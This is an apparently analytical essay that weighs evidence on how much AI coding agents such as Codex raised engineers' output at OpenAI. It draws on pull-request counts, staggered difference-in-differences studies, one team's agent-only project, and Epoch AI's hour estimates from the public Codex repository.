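Figures from 2026 are much higher, but they cover other groups. In April, OpenAI released Symphony, a system that gives every open task on a team's project board its own agent. Some teams at OpenAI merged 500 percent more pull requests, or six times as many, in their first three weeks with it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. OpenAI's post about Symphony gives 500 percent as the upper end of the increase in some teams, so other teams presumably gained less. OpenAI also said that a change seems like less effort to engineers when they don't have to supervise the agent making it, so some of the added pull requests may be changes that nobody would have bothered with before.

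The Information reported in 2026, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, that many of OpenAI's engineers had gone from two or three code changes a day to more than ten. If these changes were pull requests, those engineers were producing at least three times as many as before. Each change sets off thousands of hours of automated tests, run in parallel on many computers, and the volume had caused outages in the systems that manage OpenAI's code. The sources did not say when the increase began or give an average for all engineers. Wu also said that the gap between heavier and lighter users was still growing. The 70 percent figure from 2025 therefore probably no longer describes OpenAI's engineers.

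### Comparing users with non-users

A company could truthfully report that its engineers who use Codex merge 70 percent more pull requests than those who don't, even if Codex had no effect on anyone's output. In a company of 100 engineers, for example, the 92 who use Codex might each merge 8.5 pull requests a week while the other 8 each merge 5, a difference of 70 percent. If both groups merged at the same rates before Codex existed, Codex has not changed anyone's output.

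Something like this could easily happen at OpenAI. When 92 percent of technical staff use a tool, the remaining 8 percent are unlikely to be typical engineers. Some may be managers who seldom write code, and others may work on problems that take weeks and result in a single pull request.

The definition of a user can also create a gap in pull requests between users and non-users, even if Codex has no effect. An engineer who spends a week interviewing job candidates has no reason to open Codex and merges nothing. If OpenAI counted users week by week, this engineer would count as a non-user in quiet weeks and a user in productive ones. Wu's comparison of heavier and lighter users has the same weakness, because people with more code to write have more reason to use a coding agent.

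### Splitting the same work into more pull requests

Comparing the same engineers before and after adoption avoids that problem, but it still counts every pull request equally. Suppose an engineer used to deliver 1,700 lines of changes in 10 pull requests, and with Codex she delivers the same number of lines in 17. Her count has risen by 70 percent, though the amount of work is the same.

An engineer might split the same work into more pull requests without trying to improve her numbers, because smaller changes are easier to review and Codex makes it less tedious to open a separate pull request for each one. The 70 percent rise could also understate the growth in code, if agents make each pull request larger.

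Mistakes can raise the count too. If an engineer merges a faulty change, then a second pull request to undo it and a third with a corrected version, the count goes up by three for one completed change.

Huet anticipated part of this objection in December. He said that the additional pull requests "get merged in production" and were real features, "not extra noise". A count of merged pull requests excludes drafts that reviewers rejected, but it can still rise if engineers split the same work into smaller pull requests. Huet gave no figures on the size of the changes or on how many were later reverted.

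### What else changes between before and after

Engineers tend to become more productive as they learn a company's code. Suppose a new engineer merges 5 pull requests a week in her first months, starts using Codex in July and merges 8.5 a week by November. Her output has risen by 70 percent "since adopting Codex". A colleague who joined on the same day and never used Codex has gone from 5 to 7.5. If she would have improved as much as he did without Codex, then Codex raised her output from 7.5 to 8.5, or by 13 percent. This growth in experience inflates the result more when new hires make up more of the sample.

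Better models complicate the comparison in another way. OpenAI's October announcement came three weeks after the launch of GPT-5-Codex, a model built for the tool. If engineers gained 20 percent when they first adopted Codex and much more when the new model arrived, the total would still be a gain from using Codex, but a poor measure of the initial effect of adopting it. The newer models also improved other AI products, including ChatGPT, so engineers would probably have gained something without Codex.

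Faster code review could also have increased the number of merged pull requests. According to the description of the episode on Lenny's Podcast, OpenAI cut code review times from 10–15 minutes to 2–3 minutes. If reviews became faster for everyone, even engineers who never gave Codex a task could merge more. Comparing each engineer's output before and after adopting Codex would count that gain as an effect of adoption, while comparing users with non-users would mostly exclude it.

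### A study with a comparison group

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the kind of data that OpenAI hasn't published. The data come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of when each person used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

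A simple comparison shows a 109 percent increase, from an average of 21.2 pull requests per developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, as in the example of the 92 engineers. For this reason, He and colleagues never directly compared the output of adopters with that of non-adopters.

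They instead measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a product launch raised everyone's output by 10 percent in a month, the subtraction removes that 10 percent. Economists call this method "staggered difference-in-differences", where "staggered" means that people adopted AI at different times.

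The estimated gain shrinks as the controls become stricter:

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 109 percent |
| Each developer's own change, allowing for one company-wide shift after the announcement | 72 percent |
| The same, allowing for a separate company-wide shift in every month | 46 percent |

He and colleagues prefer the last figure. The middle one is almost the same as OpenAI's, and it already includes more controls than OpenAI has described for any version of its claim.

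Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the 46 percent gain came as the developer used it more. Someone who measured only the first few weeks would therefore have found a small effect. A related calculation, with weaker controls, put the total gain at 51 percent after three months, 55 percent after six and 99 percent after nine.

It is less clear that practice caused the later growth. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, and the models improved during the same months. He and colleagues tried to separate out the effect of new models, but an invented model release in August 2025 appeared to matter as much as the real ones. They concluded that their data could not distinguish the effect of practice from that of better models.

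#### Was it real work?

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, though they had a reason to, because the company had made pull requests its official target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers also worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

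The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which barely changed the estimates. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Neither measure gave any sign of a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems.

Code review changed much more. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. So a pull request merged in 2026 had often passed a different kind of check from one merged in 2024. This weakens Huet's argument that OpenAI's extra pull requests must be worthwhile because they were merged. Codex reviews pull requests at OpenAI too, and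 the company hasn't said how often a human also reads them.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70 percent. By the end of that period, it was spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request.

#### The authors' cautions

Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. If the keenest developers changed their working habits in the same month they adopted AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of those changes. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method, and the two methods that use only developers who have not yet adopted AI as controls give results that are hard to distinguish from zero. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect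 that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

They also treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company placed no limits on AI spending and had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44 percent. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12 percent, which could have been due to chance. OpenAI also gives its staff generous access to AI, so the upper bound may not apply there.

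### From pull requests to finished software

More merged code does not always lead to more software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never did and who had been equally active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because a developer who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately. OpenAI's non-users could pose the same problem if some use a competing agent.

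Three generations of tools together raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, measured in commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases, the numbered versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30 percent. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and for agents that work alongside the developer:

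| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents | Codex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 percent | 741 percent | 793 percent |
| Commits | 36 percent | 109 percent | 94 percent |
| Pull requests | 11 percent | 65 percent | 62 percent |
| Projects worked on | 14 percent | 26 percent | 15 percent |
| Releases | 10 percent | 20 percent | 0.2 percent |

The Codex column leaves out pull requests that the agent opened by itself in the cloud. These equaled another 80 percent of the developers' earlier number, bringing the total increase to about 140 percent.

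The estimated effect of Codex on releases is near zero, but the estimate is imprecise. It includes only adopters who had published a release shortly before they started using Codex, about 3,000 of the 41,000, and its margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way. Demirer and colleagues also caution that differences between tools may come from the people who chose them.

Their explanation for the decline from lines to releases is that people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and found that additional code is a poor substitute for human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor of X while human effort stays the same, the usual formula for such a model, with their fitted values, makes the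 next stage grow by a factor of

(0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the model, tripling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by only 53 percent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than 59 percent. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and these figures leave out the help that agents can also give with the later stages.

They also tested whether developers adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software that has no AI in it, made far more commits at first. After about 20 weeks the increase had fallen to 23 percent, and Docker may have caused some of that. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan without AI features showed a similar early burst and no lasting gain. These early bursts are a reason to be careful with the 500 percent figure that OpenAI reported from the first three weeks of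 Symphony.

Their evidence points to better models, rather than practice, as the reason the gain grew. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain held fairly steady for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such growth.

Publishing more software also does not guarantee that people will use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from the number of ratings, did not increase.

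### How plausible is 70 percent?

The 70 percent increase is believable as a description of how many pull requests OpenAI's engineers merged in late 2025. Codex users on GitHub showed an even larger rise, though many of them had merged little before, and the effects on commits were largest among the least active developers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the increase reached 51 percent three months after adoption. Seventy percent is on the high side for October, since nearly half of OpenAI's engineers had started using Codex only after July. But they had unusually good access to the tool and to the people who built it.

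Codex probably caused only part of the 70 percent increase in pull requests. The closest comparable estimate, by He and colleagues, already accounted for lasting differences between developers, and it fell from 72 to 46 percent when they also accounted for what else was happening each month at the company they studied. For OpenAI in autumn 2025, an effect between 20 and 50 percent seems more likely, though nobody can check this without OpenAI's data. By mid-2026, the effect may well have been larger than 70 percent, given the later reports and better models. Epoch AI has looked for such a change in the public record of the Codex repository.

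If Codex did cause the whole 70 percent increase, an engineer who used to merge 10 pull requests would now merge 17 in the same time. The extra seven may be work she would otherwise have left undone, so she could not necessarily do her old job in three days a week. People usually start with the work that matters most, so the extra seven may also be worth less. If each is worth a quarter as much as one of the original ten, the value of her work has risen by about 18 percent.

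Her colleagues would also have 70 percent more changes to review and test. If people's capacity for that work stayed the same, 70 percent more pull requests would lead to about 35 percent more projects and 22 percent more releases, according to the formula fitted to Demirer and colleagues' data.

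## The team that let Codex write all its code

In late August 2025 a small team at OpenAI started a software project under the rule that no person could write any of its code. Lopopolo, the engineer who set the rule, reported the results in February 2026. In five months Codex had generated about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI staff had used the product, some of them daily, and people outside the company were testing it.

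The team also gave agents most of the reviewing and testing, to try to get around the human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues described.

The product was a desktop app containing an AI agent for office work other than coding, according to an April 2026 interview, *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*. One of the first jobs Lopopolo wanted it to do was sort through outage alerts when he was on call. The alerts arrived in Slack, which Codex couldn't read. To give it access, the team first needed a safe way to store login details, which required access to the computer's password store. Such chains of prerequisites were sometimes six or more levels deep.

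Lopopolo said in the Latent Space podcast *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone. He accepted this because an engineer who fixes Codex's mistakes by hand never finds out what caused them. Under the rule, the engineers had to work out which tool or piece of information was missing and then have Codex add it. He calls this "harness engineering", where the "harness" is everything that guides the agent, including the documents and checks in the repository.

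### How the work ran

An example Lopopolo gave on the podcast illustrates most of the team's method. Suppose the app sometimes waits forever for a reply from a server. The engineer on call tags Codex in Slack and asks it to add a timeout, so that the app gives up after a while. The same message asks Codex to update the team's reliability guide to require a timeout on every network call. The team can then turn that rule into an automatic check and give it to the agents that review code.

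Most tasks began as a ticket, a short description of a feature or repair. Engineers described the result they wanted and left the implementation to Codex.

Codex starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, and it can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head. The team therefore recorded its design decisions, plans for large changes, product descriptions, and even who its customers were in the repository. At first the engineers put all their instructions in one big file, but it quickly went out of date and took up space in the context window that Codex needed for the task. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents. Automatic checks now make sure the documents link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for any that no longer match the code.

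Codex also copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including the bad ones, so the team made the structure very strict. Every part of the app has the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. By April 2026 the app consisted of 750 packages, more than 100 per engineer, Lopopolo told a conference in London. He compared this to the architecture of a company with 10,000 engineers. Automatic checks reject any code that breaks the rules. One limits files to 350 lines. Another, which the team's designer had Codex write, rejects straight quotation marks in text that users see. The error messages tell Codex how to fix the problem, so it gets each instruction when it needs it.

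As the number of pull requests grew, the engineers ran out of time to test the app. They set up Codex to start a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it and read its logs. When Codex fixed a bug, it could record one video of the failure and another of the app working. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept.

Codex then reviewed its own change and requested reviews from other agents, each with a role such as security or reliability. At first the author agent acted on every comment, and some pull requests were revised repeatedly without getting closer to merging. The team told the reviewers to lean toward merging and raise only the more serious problems, and it let the author agent postpone or reject comments. By the time of the podcast, people mostly looked at code after it had merged, and then only at a sample.

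### Clean-up and the work left for people

The rules didn't prevent all bad code. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, removing what they called "AI slop" and looking for ways to prevent it. Later they wrote their standards down as rules and had Codex search for violations in the background and open pull requests to fix them. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

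People still decided what to build and turned users' complaints into requirements. They also chose when to prepare a release and approved a short test of the app before it went out. Lopopolo told Latent Space that most of his attention went to turning new product ideas into first prototypes and to the hardest reorganizations of existing code.

The team met for 45 minutes every day to keep each other up to date on what had changed. Even so, Lopopolo didn't notice for about three weeks that a colleague had replaced the tool Codex used to control the app.

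Non-engineers also added features, with mixed results. The product manager presented a written proposal at the start of one week and demonstrated the working feature at the end, without discussing it with the engineers in between. Users had it the following week. The designer tried to add a way to schedule tasks, but the code was so tangled that the team reverted it. After that, he built only the interface for such features, so the team could see whether anyone wanted them.

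### Checking the rate of 3.5 a day

Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests take about 429 engineer-days. Five months contain about 108 weekdays, so the work would take about four engineers. That fits a team that grew from three to seven if most of the newcomers arrived late. He may instead have divided by three engineers and about 150 calendar days, which gives 3.3. An average of 3.5 a day means 17.5 pull requests per engineer per week if he counted only weekdays, and 24.5 if he counted every day.

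The total probably includes more than the engineers' own tasks. The product manager and the designer also contributed changes, and the background agents opened pull requests for clean-up. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

The rate of 3.5 merged code changes per engineer each weekday is high but not extraordinary. It is not far above the two or three a day that The Information reported as the earlier norm for many OpenAI engineers. It amounts to about 76 a month, compared with an average of 44 at the company that He and colleagues studied.

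The size of the changes stands out more. A million lines across 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and Lopopolo said in London that the pull requests tended to be big enough to cause constant conflicts between engineers' changes. Not all of the million lines are program code. About 250,000 are Markdown, a simple text format, according to *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*. Some of that text is documentation, and some is part of the product, since an AI agent runs partly on written instructions. The other 750,000 lines include tests and configuration files.

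### A tenth of the time

Lopopolo wrote that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. He didn't explain how the team made that estimate. No other team built the same product by hand, and OpenAI hasn't published a forecast made before the project began.

The estimate implies that writing the code by hand would have taken about 4,290 engineer-days, or roughly 17 years of work for one person. That person would have written about 175 lines a day, not counting Markdown. This is a believable pace for new code, so the estimate could be right if it assumes that an engineer would have written as many lines as Codex did.

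But people would not have written the same code. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite parts of public software libraries because an agent could work with the result more easily, whereas engineers normally use the library itself. Seven people working by hand would also be unlikely to have divided their app into hundreds of packages. If a handwritten version had needed half as much code, the saving would have been fivefold.

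It is also unclear whether the five months include the slow start. If they do, the team must have worked about 14 times as fast as writing code by hand for the rest of the period to finish in a tenth of the time overall. But the slow start may have come earlier, since Lopopolo recalled starting with a weaker model than the one that generated the repository's first files. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a podcast page, dates his rule to June 2025, two months before the first code entered the repository. If so, the five months leave out some of the time it took to learn the method.

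Lopopolo has compared Codex's speed with his own on one task, a reorganization of code that he thought would have taken him three weeks. Codex finished it in three or four days, and he had to step in only twice after the first prompt. If three weeks is 15 working days, Codex was about four or five times as fast, though the task took far less than a fifth of his attention. This too is his own estimate, and he picked the example.

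Most companies no longer write all their code by hand. OpenAI's other engineers also used Codex, but they could still edit the code themselves. Only a comparison with a team like theirs would show whether the ban on handwritten code saved time.

### From 3.5 a day to 70 a week

In 2026 Lopopolo described much higher rates. The last column of the table assumes a five-day week.

| Period | Pull requests per engineer | Source | Per week |
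|---|---|---|---|
| First five months | 3.5 a day on average | Lopopolo | 17.5 |
| End of December 2025 | about 3.5 a day | Latent Space | 17.5 |
| January 2026, with the model GPT-5.2 | 5 to 10 a day | Latent Space | 25 to 50 |
| By June 2026, with GPT-5.5 | 70 a week | Tessl | 70 |

Tessl reported that the rate rose from 3.5 to 70 "per engineer per week", which would be a twentyfold increase. The 3.5 is almost certainly a daily rate mistaken for a weekly one, because Lopopolo says "per engineer per day" in both the Latent Space transcript and his own post. If so, the increase is fourfold, from 17.5 to 70 per five-day week.

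Seventy a week is 14 every working day, or one about every 34 minutes of an eight-hour day. The January figures make this rate plausible, but it is less certain than the earlier rates because it comes from the summary that contains the mix-up between days and weeks.

Lopopolo's other statements are hard to reconcile. In one interview he said the January gain was one or two pull requests a day, which would bring the rate to only about five a day. He also said that OpenAI's Symphony system had raised the weekly number tenfold, but on the podcast he described a fivefold gain in productivity. Ten times the January rate would be at least 250 a week, far more than the 70 reported in June. He was probably speaking loosely or thinking of a short peak. His remarks are good evidence that the rate rose a lot in the first half of 2026, but they aren't a reliable measure of the increase.

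### The Sora app for Android

OpenAI has described one other product that Codex largely built. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes how four engineers made the Android version of Sora, the company's video-generating app, between October 8 and November 5, 2025. Staff could try a version after 18 days, and the public launch followed ten days later. The app reached first place in Google's app store on launch day, and it ran without crashing 99.9 percent of the time.

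The engineers estimate that Codex wrote 85 percent of the code. They designed the app's structure themselves and wrote the login system, the basic network code and a few complete features for Codex to imitate. They also tried telling Codex to build the whole app from the iPhone version. The result worked but was unreliable and unpleasant to use, and they soon gave up on that approach. Codex couldn't see the app running, so the engineers did that testing themselves. By the end they spent their time making decisions, giving feedback and combining changes, and always had something waiting for review.

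Four weeks is very fast for an app of this kind. Hum and Marsan write that it would typically take many engineers several months, though this is again an estimate with no measured comparison. The team had a head start because the iPhone app and the servers behind it already existed. Codex could read how a feature worked on the iPhone and translate it, and the team didn't first have to work out what the product should do, as it would have with a new app.

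### New projects and old systems

Lopopolo's team could change anything that slowed Codex down. When a new version of Codex tended not to wait as long for slow commands, the engineers decided that building the app should take less than a minute. They went through three build tools in a week to meet that target. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he wouldn't expect to be able to do this in a code base "where people have opinions".

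In OpenAI's shared systems, by contrast, one team can't redesign the automated tests for its own convenience, and other teams depend on how the existing code behaves, often in ways nobody has written down.

Mistakes also do less harm in a new desktop app. A faulty change reached users only after someone had prepared a release and approved the test, and the app didn't have to be as reliable as a large online service. That made it reasonable to merge changes quickly and fix problems later, which would be reckless in a system such as one that handles payments.

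The people were unusual as well. Lopopolo chose the experiment himself, and his team advised the developers of Codex on features that it needed.

He doesn't claim that the results carry over to other repositories. On the podcast he stressed that his was "completely greenfield", meaning it contained no older code, and in another interview he said that nobody could expect good results from working this way in an old code base today. He added that some readers had given his article to a coding agent, asked it to reorganize their own repositories to match, and found this "wildly effective", but he offered no measurements. A study by He and colleagues supports his caution about old code, since it found a smaller gain in old repositories.

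The project does show that, with the models of late 2025, a few engineers could build and maintain a working app for hundreds of people without writing any of the code. This is a stronger result than a high adoption rate, because Codex had to do the difficult parts as well as the easy ones. It also gives other companies an idea of the effort involved, which included weeks of slow work at the start and a long process of writing down what experienced engineers normally keep in their heads.

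Five months is too short to show how such code ages. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know whether a system generated entirely by agents will stay coherent over the years. The Sora app won't help answer that, because OpenAI withdrew the product in April 2026, less than six months after the Android launch.

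## An outside check from the public Codex repository

Outsiders can check little of what OpenAI reports about its engineers' output, because most of the company's code is private. Codex is a partial exception, because OpenAI develops the command-line tool in a public GitHub repository but keeps the cloud version and the code-editor extension closed. Anyone can see what each change to the tool did, who merged it, and when.

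*Commit Graph*, a copy of part of the log from April 2026, is detailed. One engineer explains the design of a new installer at length, and several entries list Codex as a co-author. One change added a prompt that let customers who had run out of credits ask their workspace's owner for more. An engineer merged it on April 9, and a colleague reversed it the next day.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced a study that used this public record to look for signs that AI was speeding up the people who build Codex.

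### How Epoch AI turned code into hours

Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025, when the repository opened, and mid-June 2026. They came from 497 accounts, some presumably belonging to volunteers. OpenAI later stopped taking code from outsiders, according to its *Contributing* guide. The analysis covers 41 core contributors, whom GitHub lists as collaborators with permission to change the code. It leaves out six pull requests that imported code written elsewhere or merged a change again after it had been reversed.

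Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated how long each change would have taken without AI. They read its title, description, commit messages, line counts and a sample of the changed code. The prompt specified one experienced engineer who already knew the code, working without AI tools or even autocomplete to produce exactly the change that was merged. The estimates were to include testing and debugging, but not meetings or waiting for reviews. The prompt also included a warning against relying on length, since 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day while a mechanical change to 500 lines is quick.

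Epoch AI divided the median of the three estimates equally among the days on which the author had saved work on the pull request. It then added up each person's hours for each day and called the result a "contributor-day".

Here is how that works for one engineer's Tuesday, with invented numbers:

| Pull request | Three estimates, in hours | Median | Days with saved work | Hours counted for Tuesday |
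|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 9, 15 | 9 | Monday and Tuesday | 4.5 |
| B | 10, 16, 25 | 16 | Tuesday | 16 |
| C | 3, 5, 7.5 | 5 | Tuesday | 5 |

The total is 25.5 hours, so this Tuesday counts as a day with more than 24 hours of work, even if the engineer went home after eight hours. If she had instead started B on Monday and saved a first draft that evening, half of B's hours would move to Monday. The two days would then come to 12.5 and 17.5 hours, both under 24, although she had produced the same code. Epoch AI had no independent record of working time to check the equal split against.

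### The quarterly results

The ranges in parentheses are 90 percent confidence intervals. The first and last quarters are incomplete.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
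| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

Epoch AI leads with the rise from 2 to 8 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2 percent is a weak baseline because it represents only two of 101 contributor-days. All of 2025 is a better baseline, with 11 of 1,101 contributor-days, or 1.0 percent. In the spring of 2026 the figure was 69 of 844, or 8.2 percent. On that comparison the share grew about eightfold, and all of the growth came after the new year.

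The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if every contributor-day were independent. The same 41 people appear repeatedly, and a few engineers who each run several agents could account for most of the 69 days. New colleagues who rely heavily on agents could also raise the share without anyone else changing how they work.

#### The last quarter of 2025

Only 1.0 percent of days reached 24 estimated hours in the quarter when OpenAI was citing 70 percent more pull requests. That doesn't refute the claim, because an engineer whose days go from 5 estimated hours to 8.5 has increased her output by 70 percent and is still far below 24.

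The 12-hour column is more informative here, because a 70 percent increase in output would push any day worth between about 7 and 12 hours past 12. The share of days above 12 hours rose only from 7.1 percent in the third quarter to 7.3 percent in the fourth, so the output of a typical day on this project probably didn't rise by anywhere near 70 percent that autumn.

The gain could have come earlier, though. The repository opened in the same month as Codex's first release, and its engineers were presumably using the tool from the start, so the data include no period without Codex. Pull requests per week can also rise because people merge code on more days or split it into smaller pieces, and neither would show up as more work in a single day. The study therefore can't confirm or refute the 70 percent, but it does suggest that the larger change came a few months after OpenAI began to advertise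 that figure.

Other evidence fits that timing. The average OpenAI engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, and Lopopolo's team sped up in January with a new model. Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses company blog posts, reports that OpenAI's weekly pull requests more than doubled "since Q4", though the company was also hiring quickly.

What has happened since June is less clear. Navigara's *OpenAI — Engineering Performance*, a commercial index of work in public repositories, counted 443 commits by OpenAI in October 2026, compared with a five-month average of 689. A count of commits is much cruder than an estimate of hours, so this may not mean that less got done. The index also shows how much such estimates depend on the method. It credits 26 engineers with the output that 415 would have had in early 2025, but its baseline is six engineers in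 a quarter that ended before the Codex repository opened, so those six were working on other projects.

### How good the estimates are

The three models' estimates agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between any two models on a logarithmic scale. The estimates differed much more on the number of hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. On the invented Tuesday, the lowest estimates add up to 16 hours and the highest to 40.

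People are not very good at estimating how long software tasks take either. The Shape of Code blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* puts about two thirds of human estimates within a factor of two of the true time, and 95 percent within a factor of four.

A scale error in the models' estimates of hours would distort the most striking part of the result. If the estimates are double the true figures, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can do unaided. If they are half the true figures, the 12-hour column shows the days with 24 hours of work, and the latest share is 25 percent. The upward trend remains in either case, since both columns rise after 2025, but the increase is about eightfold in one and threefold in the other.

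The trend would be in doubt only if the models had come to overestimate more over time, which is possible. Agents often write more code than a person would for the same purpose, and the models are prompted to estimate the time needed to reproduce all of it. Agents can also write long, impressive descriptions of small changes, and these are part of the models' input too.

Epoch AI repeated the estimates for 20 random pull requests, this time with more reasoning. The median estimate changed by about 10 percent, and one pull request moved into a higher category. Giving the models the full code and tools for reading files made almost no further difference. The estimates are therefore stable, though they could still be wrong.

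Amy Deng developed the method at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and METR also made the only comparison of its estimates with human judgment. In February, METR (2026) applied the method to 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code. For 34 of those sessions, staff also estimated the time themselves. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were higher. Epoch AI cautions that this check doesn't carry over directly to its own estimates, because its models were given finished code and not the sessions that produced it.

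An advantage of counting finished code is that somebody accepted it. But the credits prompt that lasted a day would still count in full if its author was one of the 41, because the exclusion rule covers only imported code and repeated merges.

### No comparison without AI

Nobody knows what these 41 people would have merged in the same months without AI. The 24-hour threshold is useful because long working hours can't explain a day's output estimated at more than 24 hours of work. But several days of work recorded on a single day can explain it, as can an estimate that is too high.

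An experiment that let engineers use AI on a random half of their tasks and forbade it on the rest would settle more. METR (2026) has been running a study of this kind, paying developers $50 an hour, and reported in February that recruiting and keeping them was getting harder. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. An experiment like this misses the tasks where AI helps most, so it tends to underestimate AI's effect, while Epoch AI's method tends to overestimate it.

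### Why the hours are an upper bound

Without AI, the engineers would have built less software, or something simpler, rather than the same software more slowly. METR calls this task substitution.

One change from April 2026 may be an example. Codex on Windows should stay out of folders that hold a user's login keys, and its code already had a fixed list of sensitive folders to avoid. The change added a scanner that reads the user's own settings to find any others. An engineer working by hand might not have written the scanner, but the models would still have estimated the hours needed to write it.

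METR (2026) published an example in May that shows how much this can matter. Scaled up to a 40-hour week, it goes as follows. Before AI, an engineer needs one hour to write a document and five hours for a pull request, and she produces 20 documents and 4 pull requests a week. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour and does nothing for documents. She now produces 20 of each. There are three ways to say how much AI has helped her:

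- **By her old tasks:** what she used to do in 40 hours now takes 24, a gain of 67 percent.
- **By her new tasks:** what she now does in 40 hours would have taken 120 without AI, a gain of 200 percent.
- **By value:** if her work is worth the square root of documents times pull requests, its value has risen from about 8.9 to 20, a gain of 124 percent.

The new-task figure is too high because it values each of the 16 extra pull requests at five hours. Before AI, she could have written a fifth pull request by giving up five documents. She chose not to, so a fifth was worth less to her than five hours of her time.

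Epoch AI's method also assigns hours to the new tasks, and in this example it would exaggerate even more, because her documents aren't in the repository. It would count 20 hours' worth of pull requests a week before AI and 100 hours' worth after, or 4 hours' worth per workday before and 20 after. That increase is fivefold, while her work is worth only a little more than twice as much as before.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the gain in value lies between the other two figures, and that the new-task figure can exceed the gain in value by any factor. They call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which a person would never have done when it took as long as it used to. One of them started building personal apps when Claude Code could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken him months, but he hadn't been building any, so he doubts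 that his productivity has risen massively.

Such work can make up a large part of the total. When one METR employee reviewed eight of their own pull requests, 3.5 of them, accounting for about 47 percent of the estimated hours, were work they would not have done without AI. If the same share applied to the invented Tuesday, the engineer would have done only about 13.5 of its 25.5 hours of work without AI.

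The proof assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. METR notes that the order can reverse if they don't, for example when someone keeps giving an agent work it does badly. The hours are an upper bound only for work in the repository, and only if the models' estimates aren't too low.

### Whom the 41 contributors represent

Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, so the study covers less than 1 percent of a company that size. The Codex team had around 40 people in February, according to Ojstersek, but they can't all be among the 41 contributors, because many worked on the app, the editor extension or the servers. For people who did both public and private work, the study leaves out the private work, so they may have done more each day than the data show.

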